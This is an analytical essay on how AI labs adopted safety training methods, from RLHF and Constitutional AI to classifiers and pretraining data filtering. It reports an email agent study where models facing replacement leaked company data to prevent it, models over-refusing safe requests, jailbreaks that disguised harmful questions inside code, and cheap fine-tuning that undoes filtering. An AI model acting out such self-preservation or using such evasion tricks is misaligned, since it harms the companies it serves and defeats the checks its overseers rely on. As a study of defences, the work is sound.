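r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

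loss = −log σ(β log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training, so a team can train directly on a fixed set of comparisons, much as it would in SFT. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat standard RLHF at sentiment control, summarisation and simple dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as simpler to implement and more stable.

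Lambert, who used DPO to build several open models, rates its quality lower, estimating that it achieves about 80% or more of the final performance. He says it became very popular because it was far simpler and cheaper, and that it dominated open models in 2024. If he is right, many developers knowingly accepted somewhat worse results in exchange for easier experiments. This is some of the best evidence in the history of RLHF for the speed hypothesis, but it comes mostly from open-model developers, who have much less computing power than the leading labs and may have had no realistic alternative.

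Other changes reduced the need for human labels. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness. Lambert says AI now provides much of the feedback in what people still call RLHF.

By 2026, human feedback had become one part of a much longer post-training process. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, made large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems central to that process. The current approach, in which labs train several specialist models and merge them into one, began with MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it. He says labs still train on human preferences, but that this part of training is changing more slowly and gets less of the industry's attention.

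Speed does not explain this shift well. Software can check an answer faster than a person can, but long reinforcement learning runs take weeks. Labs adopted them because they made models much better at reasoning and programming. Labs evidently accept slow experiments when the product improves enough, which fits the commercial explanation.

### Speed or commercial value?

The people who developed RLHF gave several reasons for favouring it. Ouyang and colleagues praised its "clear empirical feedback loop", which they called essential for refining alignment techniques. They were comparing RLHF with abstract work on AI systems that did not yet exist, so the remark does not show that they preferred it to changing pretraining because it was quicker. They also argued that RLHF was a more cost-effective way to help their customers than training larger models, and that it imposed little safety tax,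 which mattered because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". Bai and colleagues similarly expected aligned models to be more user-friendly and "deployable" than raw ones.

Post-training can be quick. Early versions of ChatGPT claimed that they could send emails or call an Uber. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that his team fixed this with roughly 30 examples, and that the correction carried over to other abilities the model lacked. He also described the goal of post-training as producing outputs that people "will like and find useful", so speed helped his team reach a largely commercial goal.

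OpenAI does not seem to have known how valuable that goal would be. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that the 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested the chat model before its release liked it, but "no one really raved about it". He thinks it caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality.

People dispute how much of that success came from RLHF. Paul Christiano published the essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* soon after ChatGPT's release. In the comments, one critic argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and had removed a barrier to selling chatbots. Christiano replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The critic later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as a product without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

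SFT is a more useful comparison because it was quicker than RLHF and needed no reward model. OpenAI could have stopped at SFT if speed had been decisive, but it moved to RLHF, which was slower and worked better. Its davinci-002 model used only supervised training, on human-written answers and highly rated model outputs, according to *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by the data-labelling company Scale. Its successor, davinci-003, came out days before ChatGPT and used full RLHF. In the InstructGPT experiments, contractors had preferred the RLHF model to an SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time.

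The timing of other labs' adoption also favours the commercial explanation. The critic in the debate with Christiano claimed that Anthropic was the only other lab with its own RLHF pipeline when ChatGPT came out. That may be an exaggeration, but Lambert also dates the wider effort to reproduce RLHF to 2023. RLHF had been about as quick to change in early 2022, when OpenAI published its method, but ChatGPT had not yet shown how popular such a model could be.

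Speed and cost most plausibly mattered before adoption, when researchers were choosing what to try. GPT-3 was already paid for, so post-training was the natural place to look for improvements, and researchers could try SFT, RLHF and several variants on the full-size model. Labs then adopted the methods that proved most useful. The low cost of a first attempt probably mattered more than the number of rounds, since PALMS and InstructGPT both did well with very few.

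There is little sign that RLHF crowded out a better technique in these years. Ouyang and colleagues knew of a 2021 experiment in which filtering the pretraining data had made models produce less harmful text but slightly worse at predicting language. They proposed combining filtering with RLHF. The two techniques also do different jobs, because a base model trained on filtered text still only continues text. Even if pretraining had been free, OpenAI would have needed something like RLHF to turn GPT-3 into an assistant.

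## What did written constitutions change about the loop?

Collecting human judgements was the slow part of RLHF. A lab that changed its mind about how its model should behave had to write new instructions for its workers, collect new comparisons and then retrain. Anthropic faced this problem in 2022, when it realised that its assistant had become evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to sensitive questions. In its next method, a model replaced the workers in judging harm, applying a short list of written principles that Anthropic called a constitution.

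*Constitutional AI*, the paper on that method, gives four reasons for developing it. The last is explicitly about speed. The method would "reduce iteration time" because the lab would not have to collect new human labels whenever it changed the objective. The paper discusses the other three reasons at much greater length. They are using AI to help supervise AI, making the assistant less evasive, and making the principles behind its behaviour transparent.

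### Constitutional AI step by step

The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will readily answer harmful requests.

1. The assistant answers a prompt that tries to provoke harm, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. An instruction based on one of 16 principles, picked at random, tells the assistant to criticise its answer and then rewrite it. This happens four times for each prompt.
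3. Anthropic fine-tunes a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model reads them as options A and B, along with a principle, and judges which is better.
5. A reward model trains on these judgements and on human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then works as it does in RLHF.

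The labels in step 4 are probabilities. If the judging model gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 20%, the label is 75% for A. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judging model reasoned step by step first, it became overconfident, so the team limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

Anthropic produced 182,831 comparisons about harm this way and still used 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant with one trained on human judgements of harm, and rated the constitutional assistant less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. It was also almost never evasive.

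That comparison favoured the new method. Anthropic had told the testers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, but the human labels behind the older assistant predated that instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a clearer objective and not from replacing people. The outdated labels are also an example of the problem the method was meant to solve.

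The team also used the quick loop to try to correct the assistant's tone. Too much reinforcement learning had made it preachy, and it told users who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and, judging informally, thought the answers improved. Changing the number of principles, however, had no significant effect on harmlessness scores.

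With a written constitution, a lab no longer needs people to label comparisons in each round. When the principles change, a model relabels the comparisons, and the lab still has to retrain the reward model and repeat reinforcement learning. This was a worthwhile change in 2022, when human labelling was slow and reinforcement learning was fairly quick. It saves a smaller share of the time now that reinforcement learning runs can last for weeks.

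### Breaking a policy into yes-or-no questions

OpenAI had similar trouble with human labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes workers who favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. In another experiment, a model trained on human safety labels refused every safe request in the test set. The workers had supplied too few examples of bad refusals, and the team discovered this only after reinforcement learning.

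Their alternative breaks a policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities and a few scores derived from them, written φ₁ to φₙ, are added to the ordinary helpfulness reward during reinforcement learning:

total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wₙφₙ(x, y)

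The weights w₁ to wₙ determine how much each score matters. To set them, the team generated answers of varying quality and used the policy to rank them. For each pair in which answer a should beat answer b, the loss is:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of b − total reward of a)

The loss falls to zero once *a* leads by at least one point. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The team can then check the reward on held-out answers before running any reinforcement learning. The only human labels were on 518 answers, which the researchers marked themselves to tune the grader's instructions.

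Human evaluators compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The F1 score in the last column combines the other two scores with equal weight.

| Training data | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

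Although rule-based rewards gave the best balance, the model trained on human labels was the safest. It was also the safest on 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, where 99.8% of its answers were safe, compared with 96.0% for rule-based rewards. A lab that cared only about preventing unsafe answers would have kept the human labels.

Mu and colleagues say that correcting a mistake in the rules is "a much faster iteration cycle" than collecting human data again. The difference in speed was smaller in their own case than this suggests, because they repaired the human labels by inserting refusals from a list of about 50, without sending anything back to the workers. They also note that rules work better for behaviour that is easy to judge, such as whether an answer contains an apology, than for the quality of an essay.

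### Teaching the model the policy itself

With Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards, the model being trained has to infer the written policy from scores and examples, because it isn't shown the text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text directly. OpenAI used this method for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

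OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the prompt and has the model reason about the policy before answering. A reward model that is given the policy filters the resulting examples. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the examples that pass, so the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model. People write the policy but do not label the answers.

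OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and that it reached the top of the scale on many of the company's hardest safety tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, could also reason at length.

Deliberative alignment is not especially quick to update, because the model has memorised the policy and a substantial change means generating new examples and repeating both SFT and reinforcement learning. OpenAI could have left the policy in the prompt, where edits would take effect immediately, but the model would then have to process the extra text in every conversation. Choosing the slower option suggests that speed was not OpenAI's main concern here.

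### Retraining the guard and leaving the model alone

Developers can also use a constitution to train a separate classifier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used this method to defend Anthropic's models against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. They were mainly worried about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

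The constitution lists permitted topics, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model writes requests and answers for each topic, and further steps translate them, rephrase them and disguise them with known jailbreaks. Two classifiers train on the results. One reads what the user writes, and the other scores the answer token by token and can stop it partway through. To cover a new threat, Anthropic edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, leaving the main model unchanged.

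Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused too many ordinary requests. The team then wrote a new constitution about chemical weapons and trained smaller classifiers on it. The new system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more compute. The human attackers had tested only the prototype, so the evidence for the later version was weaker.

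Attackers later found weaknesses that a new list of topics could not fix. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes users who scattered a harmful question across a piece of computer code, or told the model to call chemicals food flavourings. The classifier that read the answers could not see the questions, so the disguised answers looked harmless. Anthropic changed the design so that one classifier read both together. Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the new design, about half the rate of the older one, which had 13 in 695,000. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

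The new classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the team added lightweight first-stage checks that pass only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. The final system used less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that did not affect users. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody extracted answers to all eight test questions in the detail an undefended model would give. One component reads the main model's internal activity, so changing the main model will probably require some new classifier training too.

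A classifier that reads the policy every time it runs is even faster to update. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models that work this way. They are based on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which lets OpenAI change policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. But reasoning about a policy takes more computing and time.

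| Method | What the lab has to redo when its policy changes |
|---|---|
| RLHF | Human comparisons, reward model, reinforcement learning |
| Constitutional AI | Machine-made comparisons, reward model, reinforcement learning, and SFT if it wants new revisions |
| Rule-based rewards | Grader instructions, weights, reinforcement learning, and SFT if the ideal answers change |
| Deliberative alignment | Machine-made examples, SFT, reinforcement learning |
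| Constitutional Classifiers | Machine-made examples, classifier training |
| Classifier that reads the policy | Nothing beyond editing and testing the policy |

### From a list of rules to training material

Anthropic began training Claude with Constitutional AI in 2023, soon after it published the method. Claude's constitution has since grown from a list of principles into an explanation of how Claude should behave and why. The version published in January 2026 is over 35,000 tokens long, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). It also describes how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to output much of an earlier version, which the model had learned in training.

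Anthropic's announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, explains that Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data: material that teaches future models what the constitution contains, conversations and model answers, and rankings of possible answers. Only the rankings resemble the original use of the principles. Anthropic has also experimented with training a base model on machine-written documents and stories about Claude.

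Anthropic included explanations in the constitution because it thinks that bare rules generalise badly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the user might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. If this is right, a small edit can change behaviour in unrelated situations, and a team that tests only the behaviour it meant to change would miss those effects.

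OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI writes it mainly for people, including its own staff, who train and test models against it, whereas Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims to keep the text up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and editing the Spec has become quick enough that training is now the slower step.

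Measuring the result takes time as well. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec, designed to cover as many of its statements as possible with a few examples each. Anthropic's early work on Claude's character used only training data that Claude had written, but in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), the company called adjusting its traits "a relatively hands-on process" that relied on researchers checking how each one changed the model. Even with the labels automated, people still had to check whether an edit had done what they wanted.

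### Did labs adopt constitutions for their speed?

Cheaper labelling is another possible explanation, and it is hard to separate from speed because human labellers take both time and money. OpenAI reports that the human safety labels replaced by rule-based rewards made up only about 1% of the reward model's data and 3% of the SFT data. Unless those labels were unusually expensive, removing them saved little of the total labelling cost. Being able to change the policy without waiting for new labels was probably worth more.

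Transparency is a better explanation for why labs publish these documents than for why they train on them, since a lab could publish its policy and still pay people to apply it. Sparing workers from harmful material seems to have been a minor motive. *Constitutional AI* mentions this benefit near the end but does not include it among its four aims. The experiment also relied on 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and Anthropic later recruited hundreds more people to attack its classifiers.

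The strongest alternative to the speed hypothesis is that labs adopted written constitutions because they made models behave better. Constitutional AI, rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment all improved on the models their developers compared them with, at least in the balance between safety and usefulness, so a lab with no interest in speed would still have had good reason to adopt them. OpenAI's decision to train its policy into o1 fits this explanation better than the speed hypothesis.

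The classifiers show that running costs matter too. The first version was quick to update and worked well in tests, but Cunningham and colleagues say that its computing cost and unnecessary refusals limited its "deployment viability". They put much of their work into reducing both. Safety Reasoner is better evidence that speed matters, because OpenAI accepts a higher cost per decision in exchange for quick policy changes. OpenAI may also have wanted the more careful judgements that reasoning can give.

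Speed therefore seems to have been a reason for taking human labellers out of safety training, and Anthropic said so at the time. It explains much less about which document-based method a lab then chose.

### What a fast loop leaves untested

Faster editing doesn't show whether a model will keep to its principles in situations nobody has tested. *Constitutional AI* warns that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly observed. Automated tests can also miss the same problems as automated training. Mu and colleagues used some of the same yes-or-no statements to train and evaluate their model, and they added separate prompts and human evaluators partly for that reason.

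OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open 32-billion-parameter models on conversations that followed a written spec and included reasoning about it, much like the first stage of deliberative alignment. They then tested each model in a different setting, as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking company data. One model still misbehaved in 48% of these tests and the other in 14%.

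That baseline left out the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses. Much more fine-tuning data brought one of the models close to zero, and teaching the models about the spec before fine-tuning also helped a great deal. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) argues that unsafe behaviour that persists after deliberative alignment comes from the base model, which a lab does not change when it edits a policy and repeats post-training.

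## How far have labs taken up filtering of training data, and does it work?

Filtering pretraining data changes the base model, because the model never learns from the material a lab has removed. Testing this technique takes a pretraining run, but labs have filtered training data for safety since at least 2022. This suggests that iteration speed alone does not decide which techniques labs adopt.

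How much this counts against the hypothesis depends on what the filters remove. Most of the filtering that labs disclose removes sexual content, personal data and low-quality text. Fewer labs report removing hazardous knowledge, such as information that would help someone make a biological weapon.

### Building a filter

Most filters follow the same steps:

1. The team writes down what it wants to remove.
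2. It collects examples of unwanted and acceptable material and trains a classifier to tell them apart.
3. The classifier scores every document in the training data.
4. The team chooses a threshold and removes everything that scores above it.
5. The lab trains a model on what is left. To measure the filter's effect, it also needs a matching model trained on the unfiltered data.

The threshold is a compromise between recall, the share of the unwanted material that the filter catches, and precision, the share of the removed material that was unwanted. Lowering the threshold removes more unwanted material, but also more harmless material.

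A team can repeat the first four steps quickly. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from June 2022, explains how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of its image generator's training data. OpenAI started with a few hundred examples in each category. To improve the classifier, people then labelled images it had flagged, to correct false alarms, and images similar to those it tended to miss. Finding these images and retraining the classifier took minutes. OpenAI set a low threshold for removing images, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rules.

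To check the filters' effect, OpenAI had to train two versions of an earlier image model, one with the filters and one without. The filtered version produced less explicit material, but it also drew almost only men when asked for "a ceo", a bias that was much weaker in the unfiltered version. The filters had removed more pictures of women than of men, and captions containing "woman" had fallen by 14%, compared with 6% for "man".

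Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it could count words in captions within minutes, without training another image model. It corrected the imbalance by giving some images more weight. Another classifier estimated the probability, p, that an image came from the unfiltered dataset, and OpenAI multiplied that image's training loss by p/(1 − p), so an image with p = 0.8 counted four times. This reduced the change in both words' frequency to about 1%. OpenAI changed the filters themselves only with the next model. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes looser general filters, with narrower ones for the worst material, and acknowledges that the filtering classifier itself may have learned a bias.

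### When a better classifier makes a worse filter

A classifier's test scores can mislead a team about how the filter will affect a model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers compared six methods, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply a written constitution. They had no labelled documents to test the methods on, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones.

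Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the constitution had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the team scanned everything with the small classifier and also tried a two-step version that used Claude as well. When they trained models on the results, the two-step filter slightly increased a model's knowledge of these weapons. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones in the test. The classifier's score was a poor surrogate endpoint, to use the term from the cancer studies, and Anthropic discovered this only by pretraining models.

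The small classifier worked better alone. Filtering with it reduced a medium-sized model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 points out of 8.7). Scores on general knowledge, prose, code and ordinary science did not fall significantly. The effect is modest, but there was little room for a large one because the model started only 8.7 points above chance.

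### How much knowledge filtering removes

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a larger effect. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their full filter checked each document against a list of biological keywords and sent any document containing at least two of them to a classifier, which decided whether to remove it. The keyword check cleared more than 91% of the documents without needing the classifier, so the classifier had little to read and used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed for training.

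The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. Training one model on the same chips would take more than ten days, based on the 20,000 chip-hours that Tice and colleagues reported for models of this size. Testing a classifier is therefore faster than testing its effect on a trained model, and the gap is much wider for a frontier model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to prevent models from guessing their way through the standard test of hazardous biology knowledge, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a separate version had the model being tested rate each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce performance on unrelated subjects, even when the filter skipped the classifier and removed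 every document the keyword list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data.

These results are much stronger than Anthropic's, probably because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much data rather than too little, and because they trained their models until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the public test, so filtering had more knowledge to keep out.

Filtering also seems to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. When they hid individual tokens and kept the rest of each document, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the training compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction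 was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, reports the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest to the largest size, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

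This trend matters for labs that rely on experiments on small models as proxies for larger ones. In the mutation test, filtering had a statistically clear effect only in the two largest models, with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford likewise found that their smaller models did too badly on medical exams to show whether filtering helped. A lab that ran only these kinds of tests on small models might have concluded that filtering does nothing. Both teams saw an effect in small models when they measured prediction loss, so small experiments can be informative if they use a sensitive measure.

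None of these experiments used a frontier-sized model. Because of the cost, the protein study trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes. Filtering's success at removing bodies of knowledge may also not extend to other targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains than on narrower behaviours.

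### How hard it is to undo

The strongest argument for filtering is its tamper resistance, the effort needed to undo a safeguard by further training. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters, remove any external classifiers, and fine-tune away refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier work had found that safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within several hundred steps. One of the best such safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

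Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of this research but costs very little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing. They also measured the cost for their own protein models by fine-tuning them on the withheld data until they matched unfiltered ones. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79. Fine-tuning it took less than half a percent of the computing used to pretrain it, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

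These figures apply to an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. The cost also rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But an attacker may not need to restore all the filtered knowledge. Scale and several research partners reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biology models, where common techniques can recover it.

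Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made it harder to get answers this way, and the two methods together resisted several attacks better than either did alone. No combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. An assistant that can search the web is similar to a model given the passage in its prompt, even if the lab keeps control of its parameters.

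*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, designed for when some hazardous text gets past the filter. The team reserves a few of the model's internal components for the unwanted subject. Text that a classifier labels as hazardous can change only those components. For text confidently labelled as harmless, training switches the reserved components off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model normally. After training, the team sets the reserved components to zero.

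The method, called selective gradient masking, tolerates labelling mistakes because unlabelled hazardous text also tends to change mainly the reserved components. Shilov and colleagues tested it by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of general knowledge, it removed more biology than filtering did, although reaching that level took 6% more computing. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the removed knowledge, compared with 13 million for a leading method applied after pretraining. Undoing ordinary filtering took 85 million or 92 million tokens, depending on how much the filter removed, so the method's advantage over filtering was that it kept more of the other knowledge.

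### What labs say they remove

Labs' documents show a gap between routine filtering and the removal of hazardous knowledge. The table draws on OpenAI's account of DALL·E 2 and its cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and gpt-oss, the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The newest entries come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters.

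| Date | Model | Routine filtering disclosed | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Violent and sexual images, near-duplicates | Not mentioned |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Erotic text | Not mentioned |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Sexual, hateful and violent material, personal data | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | Harmful content in general | Mainly biological, using GPT-4o's filters |
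| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "Deduplication and classification" | Not mentioned |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Quality, "safety", personal data, illegal content | Not mentioned |
| November 2026 | Beam | Duplicates, personal data, sexual content | Not mentioned |

Removing sexual and personal material is weak evidence that a lab has adopted a safety technique, because labs have commercial and legal reasons to do so whatever they think about AI risk. Only GPT-4o and gpt-oss are clear cases of filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data.

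When a lab doesn't mention filtering out dangerous knowledge, it is hard to tell whether it did any. The EU form has a question about how a company removes illegal content but none about dangerous knowledge. OpenAI left the optional field for other information empty, but it may still be using the filters it built for GPT-4o. Anthropic could have used its classifiers to remove almost anything. The Beam report is more informative. It contains a promise that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which suggests that Beam's data went through no such filter.

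Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs use basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues compiled a similar list in 2025, which included Anthropic. They noted that none of the developers explained precisely what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had judged the result. Neither list names a Chinese lab, though both give only examples.

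The clearest adopters of data filtering are developers of open biology models. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. The makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

### Why labs adopted a slow method

Long iteration loops, which the speed hypothesis treats as an obstacle to adoption, mainly make filters harder to improve. Perfecting a filter takes many training runs, but a lab can use one in a pretraining run it had already planned, and scoring the data adds little to the cost. Labs also gather far more text than they train on, so they already have a process for discarding documents and can add a safety filter to it. OpenAI even reused an old filter for gpt-oss.

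Filtering also has little visible safety tax, since models trained on filtered data show no significant loss on standard tests of knowledge and programming. This makes a filter easier for the people in charge of pretraining to approve than a new training objective. Labs can check for a loss on small models first, which takes little compute. However, whether they see one depends partly on which tests they run, and multiple-choice questions may not reveal whether a model has become less useful to a working biologist.

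The need to safeguard open-weight models explains some of the pattern. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can use classifiers to guard it, while a company that publishes the weights has few lasting safeguards besides filtering. This explanation fits gpt-oss and the biology models, but not GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI never released, or Beam, which is open but apparently lacks a hazardous-knowledge filter. Reflection judged that Beam added little risk beyond that of comparable open models, so it may have seen less need for a filter.

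The main studies of filtering hazardous knowledge came out in 2025 and 2026, so strong outside evidence can't have persuaded OpenAI to filter its training data in 2024. OpenAI may have had good internal results. It may also have acted on the plausible idea that a model can't reveal what it never learned, much as hospitals bought CAT scanners before detailed studies showed that they worked.

Anthropic is the most useful case for comparing explanations, because it studied filtering and chose to rely on Constitutional Classifiers instead. An employee who works on preventing misuse wrote in a public post that removing only information directly about chemical and biological weapons had made little difference. Removing enough to matter would probably have left the model knowing much less ordinary biology and chemistry, and models can increasingly look up information anyway. The employee also wrote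 that the classifiers protected well and were easier to update when attackers found new tricks.

Only the last of these reasons is about speed. The others concern effectiveness and the safety tax, and would apply even if pretraining were quick. The post gave no figures, though, and acknowledged that more research could have improved the filters. A lab that finds a slow method disappointing after a few attempts, and already has a quick one that works, has little reason to keep trying the slow one. From outside, this would look the same whether the quick method had crowded out the slow one or the lab had made a sensible decision.

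Anthropic also has a commercial reason to use external safeguards instead of filtering. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Filtering the training data would have removed the restricted knowledge from both products. With external safeguards, Anthropic can sell that knowledge to approved organisations and withhold it from other customers.

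### Has slow feedback kept filters crude?

Labs and researchers use fairly crude filters that remove whole documents, often based on keywords or a small classifier. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the material it targeted, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

Beam allows a direct comparison of early and late safety work on one model. In post-training, Reflection trained a model, generated prompts that made it misbehave or refuse harmless requests, added those prompts to the training data and trained again. After several rounds, it used reinforcement learning on tasks the model still got wrong. Reflection's pretraining filter used broad categories and had no comparable process for finding mistakes. The speed hypothesis predicts this difference, although Reflection may simply have thought post-training was more important.

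Filtering is crude partly for reasons unrelated to feedback. The same facts about viruses help people make both vaccines and weapons, and no number of training runs would separate the two uses. Hazardous passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford made progress on that problem by filtering tokens instead of documents, which helped more than many rounds of adjusting a document classifier could have. They took the idea from earlier research on how individual words influence a model.

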